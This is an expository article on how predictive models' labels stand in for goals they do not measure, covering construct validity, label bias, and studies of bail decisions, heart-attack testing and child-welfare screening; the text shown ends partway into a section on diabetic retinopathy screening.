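# When a predictive model's score stands in for something it does not measure

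## What a proxy is and how predictive models come to rely on one

A predictive model is a statistical rule that uses known facts about a person or thing to estimate something unknown. Hospitals use such models to choose patients for extra care, courts to help decide whom to release before trial, and lenders to judge who will repay. The rule comes from past records, so it can predict only the kind of thing those records contain, which is often not what its users want to know. A health insurer looking for the sickest patients has billing records, so its model predicts what patients will cost. A court worried about new crimes has arrest records, so its model predicts arrests.

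The *goal*, which the technical literature calls the construct, is what a decision-maker wants to know or promote but cannot observe directly, such as health need. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that people use in place of the goal, such as health spending. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, lists some familiar pairs: self-reports for well-being, clickthrough rates for user engagement, and answers on standardized tests for intelligence. Crime is also measured by proxy, since the data cover only arrests, reports and incarcerations, none of which matches actual crime one for one. Even careful people may rely on a proxy. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that much health data exists to support insurance billing, so models that predict costs are a natural product of how hospitals keep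 records.

### How a supervised model is built

Supervised learning, the usual method, starts from a table of past cases with one row per case. Most of the columns hold *features*, the facts available when someone has to decide. One column holds the *label*, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. *Training* is a search for a function f that turns the features into a close estimate of the label. For a numerical label, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, write the quantity to minimize as

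Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

where xᵢ stands for the features of case i and yᵢ for its label. The sum adds up the squared errors. R(f) is a penalty on functions so flexible that they would fit the accidents of the sample, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The goal appears nowhere in this expression. If y is spending, the search ends with a function that predicts spending, whatever anyone hoped it would find. The difference between what the label records and the goal it stands for is the *mismatch*.

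A flexible enough model can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly, so developers test it on cases they set aside. Kleinberg and colleagues did this with older Americans who had received a new hip or knee. They built 3,305 features from insurance claims dated before the operation, fitted models to 65,395 patients and measured performance on another 32,695. Their label, death between one and twelve months after surgery, was unusually close to what they wanted to know, because a patient who dies soon after the operation benefits little from the new joint.

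For a yes-or-no label, the output, or *score*, is normally an estimated probability, and its quality is often judged by two measures. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed values, so about 30% of the cases given a 30% risk should have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated model ruins its calibration but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Developers check calibration too rarely. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery, notes that studies of machine-learning models in medicine omit calibration more than any other performance measure.

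Someone still has to turn the score into a decision, commonly by picking a *threshold* and acting on every case above it. Liu and colleagues explain that the threshold may come from a budget or from weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss.

### An editor looks for important papers

Suppose the editor of a scientific journal receives 5,000 manuscripts a year and has referees for 1,000. The editor wants the important ones, meaning, roughly, papers that will make other people's research or practice go better. No database has a column for that. Several have a column for citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper, and important papers do tend to collect citations. So the editor hires a developer to predict them. (Researchers have built systems of this kind in earnest; this one and its numbers are invented.)

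The developer takes 60,000 papers, all at least five years old. The features are all available on the day of submission: the words of the abstract, the field, the length of the reference list, and how often others have cited the authors' earlier work. The label is 1 if the paper ranked in the most-cited tenth of its year after five years, and 0 otherwise. The developer trains the model on 48,000 papers and tests it on the other 12,000. The model does well on the test papers, with an AUC of 0.85, and about 30% of those with scores near 0.30 did reach the top tenth. A threshold of 0.15 would pass roughly 1,000 manuscripts a year, which suits the referees.

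In the developer's files, the output column is called "probability of top-tenth citations at five years". That name is too long for a screen, so the designer of the editor's page heads the column "importance score" and shows 0.60 as 60.

The word changes meaning at this step, although no calculation happens and no new data come in. The people who chose citations as the label knew it was a compromise, but the new heading no longer shows that. Before the change, 0.60 was a forecast that anyone could check by waiting five years, gathering the papers that scored about 0.60, and counting how many reached the top tenth. After the change, people take the same number as a measurement of a quality that nobody measured in either the training data or the test data. They soon misread the AUC too, using a figure about citations to describe how well the system finds important papers.

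The editor then receives two manuscripts. One is a survey of a crowded field by well-known authors, and it scores 60. The other, from a small group, shows that a commonly used drug dose has no effect, and it scores 4. The editor sends the survey to referees and rejects the dosing paper, which another journal publishes. Five years later, the survey has 400 citations. The dosing paper has 11, and hospitals have stopped giving the dose. The model's predictions were right for both papers, so a developer looking for errors would find none, even though the editor rejected just the kind of paper the system was supposed to catch.

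### The three links

The editor's use of the score rests on three separate claims, and so does every use of this kind:

1. The score predicts the proxy.
2. The proxy tracks the goal.
3. Acting on the score advances the goal.

Ordinary testing checks only that the score predicts the proxy. The 12,000 test papers carry the same label as the training papers, so a larger test set would only measure more precisely how well the score predicts citations. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in criminal justice, where a model that looks accurate on re-arrests may be quite inaccurate on actual crime, because arrest rates differ by race even for offences that people of different races commit at similar rates.

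To check whether citations track importance, the editor would need evidence from outside the table. A panel of researchers could judge the importance of a few hundred old papers without seeing their citation counts. The panel's judgments would also be a proxy, and Coston and colleagues relay a warning that a second measure may share the limitations of the first. If the panel and the citation counts were both biased towards famous authors, their agreement would be little evidence that citations track importance.

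Acting on a model's score can do harm even when the model accurately predicts an outcome everyone cares about, because the score does not measure the effect of acting on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre decides to keep the treatment for those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them low scores and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who do not benefit and withholds treatment from those who would. Survival in the low-scoring group falls further, the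 gap between the groups widens, and the model's AUC remains as good as before.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two rules an institution can use to decide whom to help. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome if the institution does nothing and Y(1) the outcome if it acts, where a high Y is bad. The institution can act where E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help given the features X, exceeds a threshold. Or it can act where the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0) is large enough, which directs help to where it changes the outcome most. The two rules can pick different people. Liu and colleagues allow that serving the neediest first may be a defensible aim, but they want institutions to choose it openly. They find that most systems follow neither rule exactly, because developers predict Y from records that already contain the effects of past decisions. The editor faced a similar choice,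 since the dosing paper had more to gain from a prominent journal than a survey by famous authors, which would be read wherever it appeared.

### Why a correlation can forecast without explaining

None of this makes correlations useless. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. A policymaker who is thinking of paying for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Write a for the action, y for the rain and u for the payoff. The value of doing a little more of a is then

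du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂y)(∂y/∂a)

The first term depends on how much rain falls, so calculating it requires a forecast. The last factor, ∂y/∂a, is the effect of the action on the rain, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, so ∂y/∂a is zero and a forecast is enough. The forecast can then use any feature that correlates with rain, such as aching knees. Many decisions about people require both a forecast and causal knowledge. A doctor's decision to treat a patient depends on how ill the patient is likely to become, and the treatment also changes how ill the patient becomes.

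A pneumonia study from the mid-1990s shows that an accurate prediction can be a poor guide to treatment. The researchers wanted to determine which patients could go home with antibiotics and which needed a hospital bed. One of their methods produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017) describes this as a true pattern in the data and explains that doctors regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which reduced their deaths. Asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner. The rule works for predicting who will die under existing care, but it doesn't mean that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would remove the care that made it true. The most accurate models in the study were neural networks, but the researchers judged them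 unsafe for real patients and used a simpler method instead. A later abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, calls the learned pattern "not necessarily right or wrong", which seems correct because whether the pattern is suitable depends on how someone intends to use it.

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) traces the difference between explaining and predicting to measurement. A theory connects constructs, for instance by claiming that trust in a website leads people to buy from it, while a statistical model connects recorded variables that measure those constructs imperfectly. Explanation requires a fitted function that resembles the theory. Prediction involves only the recorded variables, and a false function may predict better because expected squared error on a new case is the sum of irreducible noise, the square of the model's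 bias, and the variance that comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. A simplified, wrong model adds bias but can reduce the variance by more than enough to compensate. Predictive success is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified the right causes.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the editor's problem long before machine learning researchers did. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that early testing treated validity as correlation, so a test was valid for whatever it predicted. That definition works for an employer who cares about a definite outcome, but not for a test of anxiety, because no outside record establishes how anxious someone is. A committee of the American Psychological Association worked on this problem between 1950 and 1954, and two of its members published what became the classic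 account.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Asking for further evidence at this point would make no sense, they write, "because no interpretation has been made". The tester needs more evidence once someone offers the correlation as proof that the test measures "anxiety proneness". The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should produce a different result. Evidence for the anxiety interpretation could include, for example, correlations with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale. Negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against the ambition explanation.

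*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the goal. Cronbach and Meehl thought testers must investigate it whenever no available criterion is fully adequate, and wanted them to report how valid a score is rather than simply call it "valid". *Discriminant validity* is the part of construct validity that concerns whether a score avoids measuring something it should not. The editor could test for it by checking how far the importance score merely follows the authors' fame.

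A proxy can end up better than the standard people first used to judge it. People first trusted the thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved steadier than touch, fitted into a physical theory, and replaced touch as the standard for judging temperature. Establishing the thermometer as the better standard took a great deal of evidence besides the original correlation.

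Peh and colleagues note that later theorists applied validity to the interpretation and use of a test's scores rather than to the test itself, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. They apply the idea to job tests that allow an AI assistant. If a candidate pastes in the assistant's answer, the score measures the AI. Machine learning was slow to adopt these ideas. Its practitioners commonly call the label "ground truth", but Malik objected in 2020 that this truth is only something measurable, while the construct behind it stays hidden. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought construct validity into the study of algorithmic fairness, and Coston and colleagues then adapted its vocabulary to predictive algorithms.

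### Three views of the substitution

Kleinberg and colleagues represent the view that a useful correlation is enough, because when a decision depends on a forecast, an accurate forecast has value even if it doesn't explain causes. Jacobs and Wallach treat the mismatch between proxy and goal as a measurement error that builders should look for and repair. Wang and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues cite, argue that *predictive optimization* is not a legitimate way to make consequential decisions. The term means using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The three groups disagree about whether accuracy on the proxy is evidence about the goal, whether a model can score importance or quality at all, whether people trust the scores too much, and whether builders can detect the mismatch before release and meet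 their responsibility for it by disclosing it.

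## The view that a useful correlation is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues consider a predictive model's score worth using if judges, doctors or inspectors make better decisions with it than without it. They called decisions that depend on a forecast *prediction policy problems*, and argued that economists had neglected them because policy research concentrates on causes. Their examples include choosing which restaurants to inspect, which borrowers to trust and which arrested people to hold until trial.

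### From a forecast to a decision

Their study of hip and knee replacements shows how much a forecast alone might change. About 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, too soon to benefit much, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. The researchers simulated giving those patients' operations to other eligible people with moderate risk. They estimated that across Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

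Basing this policy on the forecast assumes that the riskiest patients would not have gained more from surgery than others. But they might also have been in the most pain, and so could have gained a lot even if they did not live long afterward. Kleinberg and colleagues had no measure of pain relief, so they looked at physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain. None of these varied much with predicted mortality, which is indirect evidence that the riskiest patients did not stand to gain more.

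Most programmes that use risk scores offer help to people with high scores, and they rely on the assumption that those at highest risk benefit most. This assumption lets an institution replace the causal question of whom the help would benefit most with a forecast of who will do worst without it. In the earlier notation, where a high Y is bad, the assumption is that ranking people by E[Y(0) | X] gives the same order as ranking them by E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. This holds, for example, if a treatment removes the same share of everyone's risk. A drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers one patient's risk from 40% to 30%, but another's only from 4% to 3%. The assumption fails if the people at highest risk can no longer be helped.

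Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomized trials to compare choosing people by risk with choosing them by estimated benefit. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied widely among people with the same risk. Choosing by estimated benefit worked much better than choosing by risk when the researchers gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, which no real agency can do. In most of the trials, the recorded features were not enough to estimate individual benefits accurately. An agency with similarly limited data may not be able to do much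 better than choosing people by risk.

Anyone relying on a correlation should still check that it exists, because sometimes it doesn't. Liu and colleagues describe an unemployment programme whose model predicted the length of joblessness better than earlier models in other states, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the programme's services. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) narrows the claim further with a theoretical model in which a decision-maker can take several actions, each suited to a different hidden cause of a bad outcome. For example, a school may know that a pupil will probably fail without knowing whether to offer glasses, tutoring or a bus pass. In this model, predicting the outcome never gives the best policy unless a single action is decisive.

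### The comparison with human judgement

A judge who ignores a risk score still has to guess what the defendant will do, using proxies such as the charge, the prosecutor's view or the defendant's manner in court. The judge rarely states these proxies and may weigh them differently from one day to the next. Supporters of prediction therefore compare a score with the judgement it would replace or assist, rather than with a perfect measure of dangerousness, which would be better than both but which no court has.

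In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) collect evidence that human judgement is an easy standard to beat in some respects. An early study found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on prosecutors' recommendations, though they said they considered many factors. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Studies of asylum cases found extreme differences between judges who had been randomly assigned their cases.

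Researchers who want to compare people with a model face two difficulties. The first, called *selective labels*, is that a decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Courts learn whether released defendants return for trial, but not whether jailed defendants would have. The second is the *omitted payoff*, an aim that matters to the decision-maker but that the label leaves out. A judge who jails someone with a low risk of reoffending may have misjudged the risk, or may have wanted to punish a serious crime. Researchers who count every departure from the model as a mistake assume that the judge cared only about the outcome the label records.

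### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies judges in New York who decide whether defendants await trial in jail. The researchers trained a model on data from released defendants to predict misconduct before trial, mainly failure to appear in court. The model consists of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it.

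The researchers dealt with selective labels by using the random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. The model then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. All 90 were released, so their later behaviour is on record. If the remaining 80 cause less trouble than the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. This doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

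The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. When stricter judges jailed more people, they took the extra defendants from the whole range of risk rather than starting with the riskiest. In the simulations, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk people whose current charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. It applied the habits it learned from them consistently, so inconsistency probably explains part of the judges' errors.

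The outcome labeled "crime" in these results was mostly missed court dates. The study did find reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, but 24.7% is not the share of robberies and assaults prevented. Reading it that way repeats the journal editor's mistake with the "importance score".

The researchers handled omitted payoffs partly by choosing to study bail. Sentencing also involves punishment and deterrence, but the law confined these bail judges to the risk of flight or rearrest, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. The researchers also checked other things the judges might care about, and found that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities and held up after allowing for judges' possible concern about a defendant's job or marriage. Such checks cover only the aims that somebody thought of and had data on. Rambachan reanalysed the same cases in 2024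 with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction errors. Letting a model make only the decisions where judges made such errors was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to let the model make all the decisions depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a different tool and court. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on age and criminal history. The judge saw the score and its recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Randomization let the researchers estimate the difference in error rates between the two halves without guessing what every defendant would have done if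 released without cash bail, and they found no significant difference. The recommendations on their own were worse than the judge at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime, and following them would have meant cash bail for more people who didn't need it.

The Wisconsin trial is weaker evidence against the New York result than it may look. The Wisconsin score is a much simpler model. In cases where the judge decided without it, the score recommended cash bail about 37% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Some of the score's errors may therefore come from a harsh threshold rather than a poor ranking of defendants. The New York simulations avoided that problem by holding the rate of jailing fixed. But the trial shows that a court can't infer from one successful model that its own will help. Judges also vary, so there is no single human standard to beat.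 A study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges seemed to make good use of facts outside the model, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges jailed more people with out-of-state addresses, though such an address did little to predict how a defendant would behave.

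### Testing for heart attack

Emergency doctors need to treat a blocked coronary artery quickly, but the tests that can find one are expensive, and the most definitive test carries risks of kidney failure and stroke. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. Their model used 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit to predict whether a test would lead to treatment with a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. That label is also a proxy, because it records a cardiologist's decision to treat rather than the blockage itself.

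Excessive testing was fairly easy to find because tested patients have results. The average test cost $89,714 per year of life saved, below a common limit of $150,000. But the cost was about $1.35 million per year of life saved for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and 62% of all tests exceeded the limit.

Undertesting was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the others. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied 2,738 positive results among the untested high-risk patients, in a sample where testing had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible. For some patients they could add the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that doctors had seen but that was not among the model's inputs. This lowered the predicted risk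 for 97.5% of these patients. In his lecture slides *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer therefore denies that the algorithm is the "arbiter of truth".

The researchers used the model only to decide where to look, then followed what happened to the untested patients. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of a serious cardiac event within 30 days exceeds 2%. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6% had such an event or died. That group was only 0.15% of the untested, but the four riskiest groups, together 6.9% of the untested, all had rates above 2%.

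Doctors might have recognized the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment, a consideration the label leaves out. The researchers had already excluded patients with recorded signs of frailty or a diagnosed heart problem. To exclude other such cases, they looked at untested patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap, harmless and routine whenever a doctor has the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. In the highest-risk part of this group, 4.3% had a serious event, so the doctors had apparently overlooked the risk.

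The most direct evidence came from the timing of arrivals. Staff on some shifts tested more patients than staff on others, and patients arrived on one shift or another largely by chance. Patients as a whole did no better on high-testing shifts. But among the fifth with the highest predicted risk, arriving on the highest-testing shifts instead of the lowest reduced deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This result bears on all three links. The model predicted treatment after a test, but the researchers could show that testing more of the patients with high predicted risk saved lives.

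Estimates of how many worthwhile tests doctors failed to order range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they did order, depending on the assumptions. The shifts also provide no evidence about patients whom no shift would test. Obermeyer acknowledges in his slides that the calculation of wasted tests omits a benefit, the value of knowing that a heart attack is absent. That reassurance is worth something to patients, though it is hard to believe that it is worth over a million dollars for each year of life saved.

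The study also shows that doctors use proxies of their own. The model that best predicted whether doctors would order a test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test's result used 224. Doctors gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook symptom. At the same predicted risk, patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested.

### Where this view locates the wrong

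On this view, a mismatch between a proxy and what it stands for matters only through its effects on decisions, so relying on the proxy is wrong when an available alternative would lead to better outcomes. Whoever chooses the procedure is responsible for those outcomes, even if they choose to keep the old one. If the New York simulations are right, a court that rejects the model because missed hearings are a poor measure of dangerousness will go on jailing people it could have released without any increase in misconduct. A hospital that rejects the heart attack model because its label is imperfect will go on sending home some patients whom a test would have saved. People harmed by the absence of a score are harder to identify than those it misjudges, and they seldom know that anything went wrong.

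Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the benefits of a model must be clear about how predictions lead to decisions, specify everything the decision-maker values, and construct an unbiased comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Reporting an AUC does none of these things. The gains they report are simulated and assume that courts follow the model. In practice, judges make the final decision, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The case for using a score in a particular court depends on the gain that court can expect, which may be much smaller than the simulated one.

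### Independent evidence about the goal

Showing that decisions improved requires evidence about the goal that doesn't come from the label. The heart attack study had unusually good evidence, because its data on deaths came from Social Security records, which covered both tested and untested patients, and survival is a large part of what emergency medicine is for. If the goal is to get defendants to court, missed court dates are also reasonably good evidence, because the court sees who is absent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies that use this outcome more than those that use rearrest, which depends on how many crimes people report and how much the police spend on finding offenders. If the goal is to prevent crime, a model evaluated on rearrest could appear to beat the judges partly because it is better at predicting where the police will look.

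Child protection is a harder case. In some US agencies, a model helps call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate by predicting whether the authorities will eventually remove the child from home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that a child can be in danger without needing to be removed, for instance when a social worker's visit or family support would be enough. They found cases that call workers treated as high-risk but models trained on removals did not. The workers were wrong about these children if removal is the measure, but they may have been right about the danger. Removal records also miss the benefit of the visit itself, which may make the child safer, so a successful visit can look like a false alarm.

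De-Arteaga and colleagues object that researchers who find that machines predict better than people typically assume that the recorded outcome captures everything the decision is meant to achieve. If it doesn't, the comparison can favour the model simply because the model was trained on the outcome used to score both. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training models on experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

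The same difficulty arises when health costs are used to measure need and when language models score research. The journal editor could fairly reply that human referees also favour famous authors and crowded fields, and that the score only has to do better than they do. But if citations are used to judge which does better, a referee who argued for the dosing paper will be rated below the model.

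## The view that the gap is a measurement error builders must repair

The developer who chose citations as the label settled that contest before training any model. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on biased models begin with a mismatch between a goal and the way somebody turned it into data. Nobody can directly observe a teacher's effectiveness, a family's socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Anyone who wants to measure one of these has to infer it from recorded data, and the rule for doing so is a *measurement model*. A builder who uses income to stand for socioeconomic status has adopted the model s = i (status equals income), whether or not anyone wrote it down.

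Even measuring height takes assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. With a ruler, the errors are small and fall on both sides, so the average of many measurements approaches h. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Men and women both overstate theirs, and men do it more often and by more. Another million profiles would not bring the average any closer to the truth, and nothing in the profiles would show that it was wrong.

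A wrong assumption can hurt people even when the data are accurate. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach think the developers might have caught the fault by checking whether a claimant's income came out the same whichever day the window started.

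### Seven questions about validity

That check concerns *reliability*, whether repeated measurements of something unchanged agree. A *value-added model*, which rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, gave one New York teacher with over 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, attributes unreliability to random errors and invalidity to systematic ones. A man who always overstates his height by five centimetres is therefore giving a reliable but invalid measure of it.

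Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. A builder could ask one question about each:

| Kind of validity | The builder's question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to someone who knows the subject? |
| Content | Does the label cover everything the goal includes, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with measures of the goal that already have good evidence behind them? |
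| Discriminant | Do the scores also follow something they should have little to do with? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that played no part in building them? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what researchers have reason to believe about the goal? |
| Consequential | What will happen if people use these scores, and is that acceptable? |

Face validity is easy to check but proves little. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending, would probably pass this check, since its makers drew on several theories of crime. It does worse on content validity because its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

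Testing convergent validity, which means checking a score against other measures of the same thing, can expose a bad score. One fifth-grade teacher, for example, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. But a flawed score can pass the test if the other measures share its flaw. COMPAS would probably agree with other scores that also count arrests as crimes, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives *false security*, or confidence that is justified for the proxy but not for the goal.

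Testing predictive validity requires facts from outside the model, unlike ordinary testing on held-out cases. An algorithm that used health costs to stand for medical need failed this test because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill.

Consequential validity stretches the idea of measurement furthest. Suppose a kitchen designer sets a counter to match a client's standing height, but the client uses a wheelchair. The counter is useless even though the height was measured correctly. Jacobs and Wallach include such cases because people who use measurements also change what they measure. When school districts began to fire teachers over value-added scores, some teachers taught to the test. It seems odd to call that an error in the score, but a builder who ignored it would miss much of the harm.

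Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so none of the seven questions has a yes-or-no answer. In their view, a builder has to argue for validity with evidence.

### Five sources of bias in a label

A builder who finds a mismatch needs to know where it came from and whether more data would help. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the mismatch through the process that produced the records. It uses Y* for the outcome that experts care about and Y for the label, and identifies five sources of bias.

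*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the outcome of interest (Y*) and the outcome recorded in its place (Y). For example, an employer wants to know who will do the job well but has only managers' reviews.

The other four arise when past decisions affected the outcomes or determined which outcomes anyone saw. *Intervention effects* occur when a decision changed the outcome, as aggressive treatment did for the asthmatics with pneumonia. *Selective labels* arise in child welfare because an agency learns whether a child needs foster care only if it investigated the report. The New York bail researchers faced the same problem. *Selection bias* makes the recorded cases unrepresentative. Models that predict re-arrest do worse on groups that judges used to keep in jail, because the data contain few released members of those groups. *Confounding* occurs when something outside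 the records influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as a detail a social worker heard over the phone.

Statisticians can often correct for these four, but only under certain conditions. If the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, they can estimate what would have happened under a different decision. Coston and colleagues add that this can work even if a factor is unavailable when the model is in use, as long as the training data include it. If past decision-makers relied on something that nobody recorded, the data may give only a range of possible answers. Circumstances such as the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges can sometimes narrow that range.

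Measurement error is harder, because no amount of data on Y reveals Y*. Guerdan and colleagues separate two steps that builders usually run together. In simplified form:

Ŷ* = F_m(X, D, Y)

Ŷ = F_p(X)

X stands for the features and D for past decisions. F_m is the measurement model, which turns the records into a stand-in for the goal, and F_p is the prediction model, which estimates that stand-in for new cases. A builder can learn F_p from data and test it on held-out cases, but has to base F_m on assumptions because no dataset records Y*. Builders often assume, without saying so, that Y* equals Y.

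Having several proxies helps somewhat. Latent class analysis can estimate how each proxy relates to the hidden outcome if the proxies are independent of one another once the hidden outcome is fixed. The journal editor could try it with citations, downloads and prizes, but all three are probably biased towards famous authors, which would break that condition.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment in which the builder imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what worries remain. With such a model, the editor would still have to worry about rejecting the dosing paper.

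### Misaligned attributes, targets and populations

Coston and colleagues describe three threats to a model's validity. One is target misalignment, a mismatch between label and goal. It includes omitted payoffs, where the label leaves out something decision makers care about. Child welfare workers, for example, want to protect children from both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and a model trained on only one of these may look better in testing than it turns out to be in use.

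Attribute misalignment concerns the features a model uses. Some researchers have claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces, although a large body of work has discredited the idea that character shows in the face. Any correlation in such data is likely to be an accident of how the pictures were collected. Coston and colleagues don't require every feature to be a direct cause of the outcome. For example, race was a sound risk factor for death from COVID-19 because there were plausible pathways, such as unequal access to care, even though researchers did not fully understand the link.

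Population misalignment arises when the people in the data differ from those the model will score. A lender sees defaults only among applicants who got a loan. In one study of lending, a model's predictions differed notably less between groups among approved applicants than among all applicants. Since the lender has every applicant's form, it can reweight the approved cases to resemble the whole pool, but only if the forms contain everything that affected both approval and default.

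Coston and colleagues concede that perfect alignment is generally impossible, if only because training data come from the past. They want builders to ask how large the misalignment is and whether a model belongs in that setting at all. They complain that many checklists for responsible AI are based on the assumption that the model will go ahead.

### Diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, causes more than 24,000 people in the United States to lose some of their sight each year. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a system that examines photographs of the retina and decides without a specialist whether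 to refer the patient. Some of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the system.

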